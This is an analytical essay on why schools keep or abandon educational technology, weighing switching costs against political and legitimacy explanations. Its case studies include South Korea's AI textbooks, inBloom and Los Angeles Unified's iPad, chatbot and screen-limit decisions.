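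Trends in how long systems last are harder to interpret. MindWires reported that the average age of systems in use had fallen from 8.7 to 8.0 years within months, and took this as a sign that switching costs were falling. But LisTedTECH's *System Lifespan* found that the lifespan of the systems colleges retired had risen by about six years over a 12-year period. Both findings can be true, and neither measures the cost of switching. A wave of new installations lowers the average age of systems in use, while retired systems tend to be older simply because the category has existed for longer.

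Administrative systems for finance, staff and student records last five to seven years longer than learning management systems. LisTedTECH attributes this partly to their many connections with a college's other software, which make them harder to replace, as such connections do for old government software. Switching costs would produce this pattern, but so would needing new features less often, which LisTedTECH also mentions.

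Suppliers lose colleges at very different rates, which switching costs alone would not explain, since moving courses out of one system is presumably about as hard as moving them out of another. After 14 years, Canvas had kept 95% of its installations, Brightspace 86% and Blackboard about half, which implies average losses of roughly 0.4%, 1% and 5% a year. The gap may be exaggerated, because some colleges recorded as leaving Blackboard may have moved to its newer version. Even so, a difference this large suggests that colleges leave products they dislike.

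Colleges switch learning management systems slowly, though. In 2016 Canvas won 69% of new installations but held only 17% of the market, while Blackboard won 14% and held 31%. If every college had been choosing a system from scratch, Blackboard's share would probably have collapsed within a few years. Colleges seem to have chosen new systems for their quality and moved slowly because of switching costs. Little of this movement threatened learning management systems as a category, because a college that left one normally installed another.

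### Lock-in or satisfaction

Many institutions may stay with a supplier because they like the product. High renewal rates don't show whether this is the reason, because dissatisfied customers also renew when switching is too difficult.

User surveys can do little to separate satisfaction from switching costs. The Claremont Colleges in California surveyed students and employees about leaving Sakai, an open-source learning management system. Harvey Mudd College, one of the group, reports that only 19% of students, 22% of faculty and 12% of staff favoured leaving. Opponents said that Sakai met their needs adequately and that they did not want to learn a new system or run two at once. They often cited both satisfaction and switching costs in the same answer.

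Teachers' preferences may be a product of past purchases. About half of the teachers in the EdWeek survey preferred to use only handhelds in lessons, and just 5% preferred only online calculators. School and district leaders who planned to keep investing in handhelds most often said they wanted to avoid online distractions, a real advantage unrelated to lock-in. But many of the teachers had used handhelds for years, and Farrell and Klemperer cite psychological research showing that people like a product more after choosing or receiving it. New teachers who had trained on both kinds of calculator would be better judges.

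Schools may also have kept handheld calculators because they helped pupils learn. Digital Promise's *The Rise* (2019) describes reviews that found pupils who used graphing calculators understood mathematics better and were no worse at basic skills, provided the teaching was suitable. A calculator company funded one of these reviews. The findings could justify buying graphing calculators, but they do not explain why schools preferred one brand at twice the price of another.

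Economists have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing buyers with different purchase histories. Shane Greenstein studied American federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. He found that an agency was likely to buy again from its existing supplier, even after he allowed for other reasons why the supplier might suit the agency. This is better evidence of lock-in than a renewal rate, but agencies may have had good reasons for preferring a supplier that the data did not capture. This problem can be large. A study of breakfast cereal estimated that changing brands cost households the equivalent of $3.43, more than the price of a box of any of the cereals. Changing cereals requires no retraining, so much of that figure probably reflects habit or taste.

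The most informative evidence comes from a change in switching costs that is unrelated to the product's quality. If a state builds Desmos into its tests, handhelds become easier to give up but no worse. Schools that were locked in should then stop buying them, while satisfied schools should continue. New York could serve as a comparison for as long as its exams require handhelds. Researchers would need several years of purchase records, because schools can keep using the calculators they already own for years. They would also need to account for phone bans, which could increase demand for handhelds in some states but not others.

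Schools may also overestimate switching costs. Teachers at Townsend Harris High School in Queens, New York, had used Texas Instruments calculators for more than 15 years when the school bought 200 from the French company NumWorks for its ninth-grade classes. It plans to extend them to the whole school over three years. Some staff resisted at first, but the assistant principal, Abid Choudhury, told MarketWatch, "The learning curve isn't that steep." The renewal rule assumes that a buyer knows s, but a school that has never tried another product can only guess at it.

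## The view that politics and legitimacy decide

People who think politics and legitimacy decide the outcome start from the fact that parents, voters and ministers seldom watch a lesson, so they judge a school partly by what it owns. A new technology can make a school system look modern and competent even if few teachers use it, and officials will keep paying for it as long as it has that effect. They will drop it when owning it becomes embarrassing or its supporters lose a political fight, even if pupils are learning from it.

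### Looking modern

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the argument in a 1977 article on myth and ceremony in organisations. A factory that makes bad products loses customers, but outsiders can't easily tell how much a school has taught. The school therefore depends on outsiders believing it is a proper school, and it earns that belief by having what they expect, such as certified teachers and a recognised curriculum. In some periods they have also expected a language laboratory or a computer room. Meyer and Rowan called such expectations myths because people assume the expected things are useful without checking, though some of them may be.

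Things that impress outsiders often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by *decoupling*, which means keeping the official structure for show while staff work much as before. Managers avoid close inspection because it might reveal the gap between the two. Decoupling is a good explanation of why technology goes unused after an institution adopts it. A school superintendent who equips every classroom gets most of the credit when the machines arrive, and has little to gain from counting how many teachers use them.

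In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They pointed to pressure from governments and funders, and to professional training, which gives administrators in different places the same ideas. They also argued that organisations copy one another when they are unsure what works. Copying a respected organisation takes little effort and gives some protection from blame if the technology fails everywhere.

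On this view, districts should copy each other's retreats from a technology as well as their purchases. *"더 잘해줘"만 반복하는 아이들…AI 시대 필요한 건 '사고 근육'* (김, 2026) reports that New York City has stopped pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI themselves for the 2026–27 school year. Los Angeles has set limits on screens and AI. If smaller districts follow without new evidence about learning, imitation would be a likely reason.

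### Reforms with organised defenders

Appearances can change quickly, so they don't explain why some programmes survive every change of fashion. Kirst and Meister (1985), in *Turbulence in American Secondary Schools*, looked for an explanation in the history of demands for high-school reform. On their account, a reform is more likely to last if it adds to a school's structure without disturbing what is already there, if officials can easily check compliance, and if it creates a *constituency*, an organised group that gains from the programme and will defend it.

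Vocational education had all of these advantages. The Smith-Hughes Act of 1917 gave American states federal money towards the salaries of vocational teachers. Schools offered the courses alongside academic ones, and officials could count them. The teachers formed associations that lobbied for the programme, and Congress kept funding it for decades, despite recurring doubts about whether the courses helped pupils find better jobs.

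Most classroom machines have had no defenders whose jobs depended on them. A carpentry teacher may lose a job if the carpentry programme closes, but a history teacher who likes showing films keeps teaching history without a projector. Closing Telesecundaria, however, would have closed thousands of village schools and put their teachers out of work, which may be part of the reason Mexico kept it.

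### Measuring legitimacy before the outcome

Legitimacy, like fit with teachers' work, is easy to offer as an explanation once the outcome is known. A sociologist can say that a district renewed its tablets because they made it look modern, or that it canceled them because they had become an embarrassment.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring legitimacy separately. David Deephouse did so in a 1996 study of commercial banks in Minneapolis and St Paul, using regulators' assessments and the tone of newspaper coverage. Banks whose strategies were closer to the industry norm had more approval from regulators and the press, even after he allowed for the banks' age, size and performance. Researchers studying schools could similarly record the tone of local news, the number of people signing petitions, and whether board members say they would be proud to show a product to visitors, but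 they would have to do so before the renewal vote.

Imitation is harder to test. In 1983 Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied the civil service rules that American cities adopted between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the rules, city characteristics such as size and share of immigrants helped to predict which cities adopted early, but gradually lost their predictive power. This pattern would fit later cities adopting the rules because respectable cities had them, but it could also arise without imitation if the cities with the strongest reasons went first and the remaining ones were much alike.

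Close elections offer a better test of whether politics decides. Suppose critics of a product narrowly win control of the school board in some districts and narrowly lose in others. The two groups of districts own the same product and should be similar in most other ways. If the districts where the critics won cancel it more often, politics is probably the reason.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

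South Korea's AI textbooks are a useful case for this view because much of the evidence about their legitimacy dates from before pupils used them. In early 2023 the conservative government of Yoon Suk Yeol announced that schools would start using them in 2025, first in mathematics, English and computing. The software would adjust the material to each pupil's level and give teachers data on pupils' progress. Ministers hoped it would narrow the gap between pupils who attended expensive private cramming schools and those who didn't.

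Prestige was part of the plan for AI textbooks. *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (윤, 박 and colleagues, 2023), a study for a government science foundation, describes the aim as introducing them throughout public education before any other country. A wish to look advanced fits this aim better than DiMaggio and Powell's idea of imitation, since there was nobody to copy.

The education ministry prepared the programme quickly and consulted few of the people who would use it. The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises what the state auditor found in December 2025. The ministry had made the decision in seven internal meetings. It held 22 other meetings, including forums and workshops, but did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. It invited publishers to submit products in August 2023 but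 issued the technical specifications only in December, so the publishers had to redesign their systems. The lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook told parliament that publishers of printed textbooks usually had 18 months for development and nine for official review, while publishers of the AI textbooks had 12 months and three.

Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, puts public spending at more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), including equipment and teacher training. That figure is plausible, since Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that the government allocated at least 533.3 billion won in 2024 alone. Publishers reportedly spent another 800 billion won, but this estimate deserves more caution because they were preparing to sue for damages.

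These sums did not include future subscriptions, which the ministry expected regional education offices to pay for out of their general grants. It told the offices this without consulting them first. The auditor's report gives estimated subscription fees of 336.1 billion won in 2025, rising to 1.07 trillion in 2028, for a total of about 2.8 trillion over the four years. If the programme had survived, it would soon have faced the kind of budget problem that American districts now have with laptops.

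### From mandate to voluntary use

Opposition to South Korea's AI textbooks was substantial well before their launch. In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition against them, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. Regional education leaders asked the ministry to slow down. The ministry responded by dropping Korean language and home economics from the plan and delaying social studies and science until 2027, according to *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* on UNESCO's World Education Blog. In November, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union and several civic groups sued the education minister for abuse of authority.

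The union also surveyed 2,626 teachers that December, and 98.5% called the training inadequate. The union was campaigning against the textbooks, so the teachers who answered may have been unusually hostile, but even a much lower figure would have been a bad sign three months before the launch.

The ministry had told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt the textbooks, and as late as November 2024 it sent regional offices a manual for compulsory selection. The National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, then passed a bill to strip the books of their textbook status. By this time the Assembly had impeached Yoon over his attempt to impose martial law, and the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed the bill. In January 2025 the ministry nevertheless suspended the mandate for a year and let schools choose.

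Schools had only a few weeks to decide. The ministry said that about 30% had adopted the textbooks, but *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*, in The Asia Business Daily, showed that this included schools that only planned to. *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*, from the same newspaper, gives ministry figures for each region. The table combines these counts with later ones from The Korea Herald and Rest of World.

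| Date | What the figure counts | Share of schools |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | Adoptions that the school's own committee had approved | 17.2% |
| 17 February 2025 | Schools that had selected a textbook or planned to | 32.4% |
| Start of term, March 2025 | The ministry's adoption rate | 33% |
| First semester, to July 2025 | Adoption, from data that Kang compiled | 37% |
| Second semester, from September 2025 | Adoption, from data that Kang compiled | 19% |

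Regional adoption rates varied widely around the national average. All 466 schools in the city of Daegu chose or planned to choose AI textbooks, compared with 24% in Seoul and 8% in Sejong. The same products were available everywhere, so their quality can't explain this gap.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation attributes the gap to party loyalty, noting that Daegu gave Yoon 75% of its votes in the 2022 presidential election. Other regions fit this account less well. South Gyeongsang and Ulsan also preferred Yoon, but only 10% and 15% of their schools adopted the textbooks. Gyeonggi preferred his opponent, yet 44% of its schools adopted them. The politics of the elected superintendents who run regional education offices fit better, since South Gyeongsang and Ulsan had progressive superintendents while Gyeonggi and Daegu had conservative ones. With only 17 regions, this evidence is suggestive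 at most, but schools plausibly pay more attention to the office that supervises and funds them than to how their neighbours vote.

### The launch and the new law

The textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025, for grades 3 and 4 and the first years of middle and high school. Pupils were expected to wait another week or two while schools registered the textbooks and entered timetables in a national information system. Pupils, parents and teachers then complained of factual errors, technical faults, more screen time and extra work. Ko Ho-dam, a high-school pupil on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. Teachers disagreed about the textbooks. A mathematics teacher in Pyeongtaek thought they were poor and hastily made, while an elementary teacher in Gwangmyeong found that they saved time and helped struggling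 pupils.

Yoon lost office for good in April. Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to reverse the textbook policy, won the election that followed and became president on 4 June. On 4 August the Assembly passed a new version of the bill that Choi Sang-mok had vetoed. It limited the legal definition of textbooks to printed books and e-books and took effect ten days later. Schools could still use the AI products as teaching materials but no longer had a legal claim to the government money that came with textbook status.

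Publishers expected this to end the programme. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reports that subscriptions cost between 52,500 and 90,500 won a year, and that companies thought the lower price could almost double without the subsidy. The head of the publisher Chunjae Textbook predicted that at most about 3% of schools would continue. In the semester that began in September, 2,095 schools (19%) did. Some had already set aside money for that semester, so the figure may reflect earlier budgets more than enthusiasm for the product. Even so, the actual share was about six times the prediction, perhaps because the publishers wanted to show lawmakers how much damage the bill would do.

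The publishers have had little success since then. In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a suit by Chunjae and another publisher, YBM, against the government's retreat from the mandate, as 김 (2026) reports in *'AI 교과서 축소' 반발 발행사들, 교육부 상대 행정소송 1심 각하*. The court did not rule on whether the policy itself was lawful. In August Chunjae also lost a case over the official subscription fees, according to 박 (2026) in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*.

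By late November 2026, several of the companies were cutting developers and other staff, according to the Electronic Times article *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026). In the first three quarters, Visang Education spent 37% less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both.

The government still promotes AI in schools, but in other forms. Teachers are to write textbooks for 16 new school subjects about AI, which pupils will start using in March 2028, according to 교육부's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026), a press release from the education ministry. In 2027 the education office of North Chungcheong province will test ministry software that drafts lesson plans for teachers, as 이 (2026) reports in *충북교육청, AI 공교육 전환 추진…학교폭력 감지·수업 지원*. Schools also had 0.85 devices per pupil in 2025, up from about 0.33 in 2022, according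 to Yi, Park and colleagues (2026) in *From Korea to LAC*.

This is roughly what the legitimacy view predicts. The new government dropped a product it associated with its opponents but still wanted to look advanced in AI. The fit view also deserves some credit for predicting the move towards tools for teachers.

### Whether politics ended the programme

There is strong evidence that the textbooks failed in the classroom. The auditor measured pupils' use of them from March to the end of May 2025, before the change of government. On average, only 8.1% used them on more than ten of the roughly 60 school days, and 60% never logged in. These schools had chosen the textbooks, so they were probably keener than the rest, except perhaps in places like Daegu, where nearly every school signed up.

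Teachers' answers support the same conclusion. In July the auditor surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at schools that had adopted the textbooks, and 85.5% had never used them or had stopped. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the product was little more than a digital copy of the printed book. In a survey by the publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of active users found the textbooks useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But a survey of active users leaves out most of the people who stopped using the textbooks.

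But poor use cannot have started the political retreat, because the Assembly first voted to remove textbook status, and the ministry gave up the mandate, before any of the textbooks reached an ordinary class. The auditor published its figures four months after the final law. Politics may also have reduced use, since teachers had little reason to rebuild their lessons around a textbook that could lose its status within months.

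If Yoon's party had stayed in power, the ministry might well have tried to restore the mandate in 2026, since it had made adoption voluntary for only one year. Regional offices would then have been paying for textbooks that many pupils never opened. Most likely, problems in the classroom kept use low, while politics turned what could have been years of disuse into quick abandonment. Lawmakers did this largely by removing the money, so a forecaster who watched only budgets would have predicted the abandonment without knowing its cause.

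The publishers were an organised constituency and fought hard, with employees of 14 companies taking turns to protest outside the Assembly. But the largest groups with daily experience of schools were divided or hostile, and the programme had not lasted long enough for many teachers or parents to depend on it. Kirst and Meister's argument therefore needs the qualification, at least for technology, that suppliers are weak defenders of a programme unless people inside schools join them.

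The auditor could also measure disuse, because software records every login, whereas older machines such as projectors left no record of use. This makes decoupling riskier for officials who buy AI products, because an opponent can ask for the figures. In South Korea, the Assembly asked for the audit in February 2025, before the first lesson with the software.

### inBloom

The American pupil-data service inBloom closed before anyone had measured whether it helped pupils. It opened in early 2013 with money from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. Schools kept pupils' records in separate systems that often could not exchange data. inBloom offered to combine the records so that teachers could see a fuller picture of each pupil and software companies could build products that worked in many districts.

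The database could hold hundreds of kinds of information, including disabilities and disciplinary records. Parents objected that schools could give this information to a private organisation, and share it with companies, without asking for parental consent. Louisiana withdrew its pupils' data in April 2013, and other states and districts followed. In the spring of 2014 New York's legislature barred the state from giving pupils' data to such services, and inBloom announced in April that it would close.

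There were no disappointing test scores to explain this. Poor fit with teachers' work is also an unlikely cause, because few teachers had used the service. The foundations' money meant that districts did not yet have to pay its full cost. Opponents worried about what might happen to the data, though nobody had shown that inBloom had leaked any. Their worries may still have been reasonable, since parents can object to the risk of a leak before one happens.

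inBloom was unusually easy to give up, though. Its funders were rich and well connected, but hardly any schools depended on it, so a legislator who opposed it risked few complaints from teachers. PowerSchool, a company whose software already held the records of thousands of schools, had a much worse privacy failure in December 2024, when a hacker stole data on millions of pupils and teachers. It remained a major supplier, probably because schools were using its software every day for attendance, marks and timetables.

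## Where the views predict different things: Los Angeles schools, 2013 to 2026

Most of the retreats described so far have several possible causes, because money, teachers' patience and political support often ran out within a few years of each other. The five views are easier to tell apart when some of these run out and others last. The table gives each view's prediction for four such situations.

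| View | Evaluators find no benefit, but the money continues | The subsidy ends while staff like it | Few people use it, but leaving is costly | Lessons depend on it, but parents oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Abandonment once officials see the findings | Renewal only if pupils learn from it | Abandonment, since an unused product can't help pupils | Renewal if pupils learn from it |
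| Fit | Continued use if it makes teaching easier | Use for as long as the equipment lasts | Disuse, with no clear prediction about renewal | Continued use, with teachers working around any limits |
| Budgets | Renewal until the money ends | Abandonment, unless regular funds take over | An early cut when money is short | Renewal if the regular budget covers replacement |
| Switching costs | Renewal if lessons or records depend on it | Renewal if leaving costs more than paying the full price | Renewal | Renewal, with limits where least depends on it |
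| Politics and legitimacy | Renewal until the findings embarrass someone | Renewal if staff organise to defend it | Quiet renewal until a critic publishes the usage figures | Restriction or withdrawal if parents are better organised than its defenders |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The fit view is mostly about use, so it gives little basis for predicting whether a board will renew something teachers ignore. Under the renewal rule, a product with few users is normally easy to drop, so the column on little-used technology applies mainly to systems that hold years of records. The views' predictions differ most for technology that lessons depend on and parents oppose.

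The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, has faced versions of several of these situations since 2013. Following one district keeps the state's laws, the teachers' union and the form of government roughly constant while the technology changes.

### The iPad programme

In June 2013 the Los Angeles school board approved a contract with Apple without opposition. Senior staff had assured the board that Apple's bid was the cheapest and the best (*Deasy canceled iPad program after records showed ties to vendors*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). John Deasy, the superintendent, wanted to give an iPad to every pupil, teacher and administrator, about 650,000 people, at a cost of $1.3 billion. He called this a civil-rights imperative. The iPads came with mathematics and English lessons from the publisher Pearson, a subcontractor to Apple. The lessons were unfinished,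 and the district's licence for them ran for only three years (Herold, *L.A. Schools Can't Afford Computers for All Students, Superintendent Says*, 2015).

The district paid with bonds that voters had approved for school construction. *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), the first report by the district's outside evaluators, explains that this limited the help teachers got, because bond money could buy devices and pay staff to distribute them but not pay for training teachers. The 14 specialists assigned to the first 47 schools could therefore work only with each school's leadership team, at most a tenth of its teachers. The district did not add general funds until June 2014. The effects of poor fit and of the budget are hard to separate here, because the funding rules made it harder for teachers to work the iPads into their lessons.

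Teachers and administrators disagreed about the programme from the start. In October 2013 the teachers' union surveyed its members at the first schools, and 36% of the 173 who answered the question wanted the programme to continue, according to UTLA (2013). Maruyama (2013) reports that in a separate survey, 90% of 24 administrators wanted it to continue. Neither result is a good guide to opinion across the programme. Only 15% of eligible teachers took part in the union's survey, and 92% of respondents taught in high schools, where iPad use was lowest. About three-quarters of those who reported how long their pupils had been using iPads said five weeks or less. Still, 70% of the teachers expected iPads to increase pupils' motivation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mixed reaction to iPad rollout from L.A. teachers and administrators* (2013). The teachers' main complaints were about training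 and unreliable wireless connections.

The evaluators found more iPad use than the programme's reputation suggests. In May 2014 they visited 245 classrooms for 10 to 15 minutes each. They saw iPads in use in 48% of those in programme schools, but saw the Pearson lessons in use in only one of the 245. Teachers could not rely on lessons with missing units, and a few forgotten passwords could hold up a whole class.

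*Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015) found that about 69% of pupils' iPads connected to the district's network in an average week of the second year. This time the evaluators watched 85 classrooms for 40 minutes each and saw iPads in use in nearly 70%, though the longer visits and a sample that excluded schools with little or no use probably raised the figure. The most common use of technology was teachers addressing the whole class. In 40 classrooms they were displaying instructions, information or pupils' work, much as they might have with an overhead projector. Pupils were composing projects in only nine classrooms.

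The devices did lead pupils to use technology somewhat more often. In spring 2014, 44% of pupils in the programme's schools reported using it daily or almost daily in English lessons, compared with 32% in similar schools outside the programme. But the evaluation covered only how schools ran the programme and used the devices, so the district still did not know whether pupils were learning more.

### Who ended the iPad programme

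Deasy cancelled the Apple contract on 25 August 2014. An internal report had criticised the bidding, and newly released emails showed that he and his deputy, Jaime Aquino, had discussed the project with Apple and Pearson executives long before it began. In May 2012 Aquino had written to Pearson that they would need to ensure its bid was "the lowest one." Deasy said the conversations were only about a small pilot and denied any wrongdoing. The evaluators didn't deliver their first report until September, so its findings can't have forced his decision.

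At first Deasy dropped the vendor but kept the plan. He reopened the bidding, then resigned under pressure, and in November the district announced that more schools would get devices. In December the FBI seized documents about the original contract, and Deasy's successor, Ramon Cortines, shelved the contract, citing "too many innuendos, rumors, etc.", according to eWeek's *iPad Contract for Los Angeles Schools Is Canceled*. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2017 without filing charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. attorney won't file charges* (2017).

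Cortines abandoned the goal of a device for every pupil in February 2015, saying the district had never worked out how to pay for the devices over time. He listed replacement, teacher training and new curriculum licences among the costs. By then the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads with Pearson's lessons (Molnar, 2015, *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula*), or about $612 each. At that price, replacing a quarter of 650,000 devices every year would cost about $100 million.

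The budget view explains this second decision well, but money was not the only pressure. Most challengers in the March 2015 board elections were attacking incumbents over the iPads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Unified says it can't afford 'computer for all' plan* (2015). Cortines planned to spend $1 billion of bond money to repair old campuses, so he was partly choosing buildings over computers. Without the scandal, the district would probably have bought many more iPads before it faced the full cost of replacing them.

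Results and fit better explain the end of the Pearson lessons. In April 2015 the district stopped buying them and demanded a refund, seven months after the evaluators had found them almost unused. The findings may have strengthened the district's case, but LAist reports that many teachers had already decided the lessons did not suit their pupils and stopped using them. Switching costs were no obstacle, since hardly any lessons depended on the software. Pearson eventually paid $6.45 million (Herold, 2015, *Pearson to Pay L.A. Schools $6.5 Million Over Botched Digital Curriculum*), about 9% of what the district had paid Apple.

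The iPads stayed in use. The district also had more than 18,000 laptops, and it let a group of high schools choose among three other kinds of device. California's new standardised tests required computers, so schools had a reason to keep some devices whatever happened to Apple's contract. Los Angeles had abandoned a supplier's contract and the goal of a device for every pupil, but classroom computing continued to spread.

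### The pandemic and the "Ed" chatbot

When schools closed in March 2020, pupils without a device could not attend lessons. The district therefore returned to providing one for every pupil, five years after Cortines had called it unaffordable. Nick Melvoin, a board member, later called the devices a "necessary lifeline" in LAUSD's *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin's Resolution*, and said that screen limits had disappeared "seemingly overnight". The district did not make this change because of new evidence that computers improved ordinary lessons. Teachers also had little choice about using the devices, because they were teaching remotely.

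Federal relief helped pay for devices across the country, which fits the budget view. But the emergency also made devices more useful, because pupils without them would have had no lessons. The period after pupils had returned to classrooms and the September 2024 deadline for relief money had passed is a better test of the views. Los Angeles still had its devices in 2026, and by then lessons, homework and tests depended on them, as the switching-cost view would predict.

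In March 2024, before the relief deadline, the district launched a chatbot called "Ed" that it said would "revolutionize how K-12 education is tailored to meet individual needs." The company AllHere built it under a deal that LA School Report put at $6.2 million, less than half a percent of the planned cost of the iPad programme. The district promoted Ed as the first of its kind, so no other district's results could have shown whether it worked. AllHere then suddenly collapsed amid allegations that it had mishandled pupils' data (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*).

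None of the five views would have predicted Ed's end from conditions inside the district. Its supplier failed, so neither the board nor the teachers had to reject it. The budget view comes closest if it counts investors' money as a kind of subsidy, since a young company can sell to schools only while someone covers its losses. Forecasters should therefore check a supplier's finances as well as a district's. Natalie Milman, a professor at George Washington University, told Education Week (2026) that districts should try a tool with a small group of its intended users before launching it widely. Such a trial would probably expose poor fit, but it might not reveal that the company was about to fail.

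### The vote to limit screens

On 21 April 2026 the board voted 6–0, with one recusal, to limit pupils' screen time. It told the district to remove devices from classes up to first grade, set limits for older pupils and block YouTube on school devices. Families could still choose to have a device at home.

Parents did the most to force the decision. Schools Beyond Screens, a group founded by Los Angeles parents and teachers, campaigned for more than a year, and the vote followed months of petitions and demonstrations, according to OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026). Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had launched Ed, was no longer running the district day to day, so the board had less reason to fear that he would defend the old policy. He resigned in June, after the board had planned a vote on firing him for cause, according to Dale and Yu's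 *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* (2026).

The evidence before the board was mixed. Langreo and Prothero note that research links screen time to worse learning and mental health, but that there are fewer studies of screen use in class. In a national survey of educators in early 2026, majorities said educational technology harmed pupils' well-being and behaviour, but a majority also said it helped pupils master content and skills. Richard Culatta, who heads the education association ISTE+ASCD, objected that the policy should have been based on how pupils used their screen time, not on the number of minutes. The results view can't easily explain a limit on total time, because the same limit applies to a good mathematics program and a poor one.

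Teachers were divided too. Anna Soffer, a sixth-grade teacher in the district, told Gecker (*America's tech-filled classrooms are facing a backlash against school-assigned devices*, 2026) that she favoured pen and paper but had to use laptops and apps for certain activities. Another Los Angeles teacher said he relied on devices because money was short: "We have a lab space, but we do not have a lab budget" (Michigan Public, *The school year begins in LA with one big change*, 2026).

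The limits the board approved in June, which newspapers called a crackdown, allow far more computer use than schools managed in the mid-1990s, when they were trying to encourage it. Pupils in grades 2 to 5 may use school devices for 60 minutes a day, and older pupils for 120, including homework (K-12 Dive, 2026). That allows five or ten hours a week, depending on grade, compared with the one or two that Cuban reported for the earlier period.

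Politics and switching costs each explain part of this outcome. Organised parents got the board to act, but it removed all devices only for the youngest pupils, who don't take the state's computer-based tests. Worry about small children would lead to the same rule, so the age limit alone is weak evidence for switching costs. The budget view also has some support. The vote came about a year and a half after the relief deadline, when many pandemic devices were nearing replacement, and the resolution encouraged grades 2 to 5 to use shared device carts or computer labs, which require fewer machines.

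### The contract review

The resolution also ordered a public report on all of the district's classroom technology contracts. The teachers' union valued those contracts at $1.6 billion, according to Gecker. PESP (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against private equity, gives the same sum for only the 72% of active technology contracts that dated from after the board gave Carvalho emergency power to award contracts without competitive bids. If that percentage refers to value, all the active contracts would be worth about $2.2 billion. Both organisations were criticising the spending, and their figures are commitments over the life of the contracts, not annual payments.

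There is apparently no public record yet of what the review found, or of any contract the district cancelled because of it. The resolution itself did not cancel any contracts. So far, the board has restricted use but left the district's adoptions in place.

The review's decision on i-Ready, an online assessment that the district made compulsory in 2023, could help to distinguish the views. Board member Kelly Gonez added i-Ready to the review, and some of the audience cheered when members mentioned it, according to The Educator's Room. If politics decides, i-Ready should be among the first contracts to go. If switching costs decide, the district should keep it, because it holds several years of pupils' scores, and drop small apps that few teachers use. If results decide, an independent study of i-Ready's effect on pupils should matter most.

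The district's finances could soon make this test harder to interpret. In October 2026 a state agency found that Los Angeles Unified could become insolvent by 2028 because of overspending, falling enrolment and rising costs (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD at high risk of insolvency, state education finance agency finds*). Officials may cut the most expensive contracts first, whatever parents think of them. Cuts made before the insolvency warning would have been better evidence for the political view than cuts made now.

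### The block on generative AI

In early September 2026, Los Angeles officials revealed that software was blocking all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The block applies for the current school year. Teachers may still use AI on district devices, and the district has no policy yet on pupils' use of AI on their own devices. Under the previous year's rules, older pupils could use AI after completing lessons on digital responsibility.

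*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators imposed a moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time policy, without a board vote. Board members learned of it at the first meeting of a committee on AI, and Melvoin said he felt "some discomfort" that such a step "didn't really come from the board." Campaigning parents who had come to the same meeting to demand a moratorium learned that the district had already imposed one. New York City announced its own restrictions that day, but the Los Angeles block was already in place, so the administrators were not copying that announcement.

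Political pressure evidently led to the block without a formal decision. The administrators had seen the board vote unanimously for the parents' position in June, and could guess that nobody would punish them for going further. The block was also cheap, easy to enforce, and broke no contract. Officials gave the board's screen-time policy as the reason and cited no new finding about AI and learning. The exemption for teachers matches the fit view's prediction that AI would do better as a tool for teachers than for pupils.

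The best evidence from Los Angeles that switching costs matter is that the district treated laptops and AI differently. Older pupils kept their laptops, with a time limit, but lost all access to generative AI on school devices. The same parents campaigned against both in the same year, so opposition alone does not explain the difference. Much of the pupils' schoolwork already required a laptop, whereas few courses could yet have depended on pupils using AI. The comparison is not conclusive, because the AI block is temporary and parents and administrators may simply have thought AI more harmful.

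### What one district cannot show

The political causes of Los Angeles's decisions are unusually well recorded because reporters obtained the district's emails and internal reports, and federal agents seized its documents. When a small district lets a licence lapse because it has run out of money, there may be no news story. A history of Los Angeles therefore probably makes politics look more important than it is in most districts.

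The district was only roughly the same institution throughout the period. Its enrolment fell from about 641,000 to a little over 400,000, its superintendents changed, and a pandemic altered what families expected from schools. Each decision also affected the next. After the iPads and Ed, the board had more reason to distrust technology contracts in 2026. Five linked episodes can't establish a base rate, and they can't show what would have happened if the emails had stayed private or AllHere had survived.

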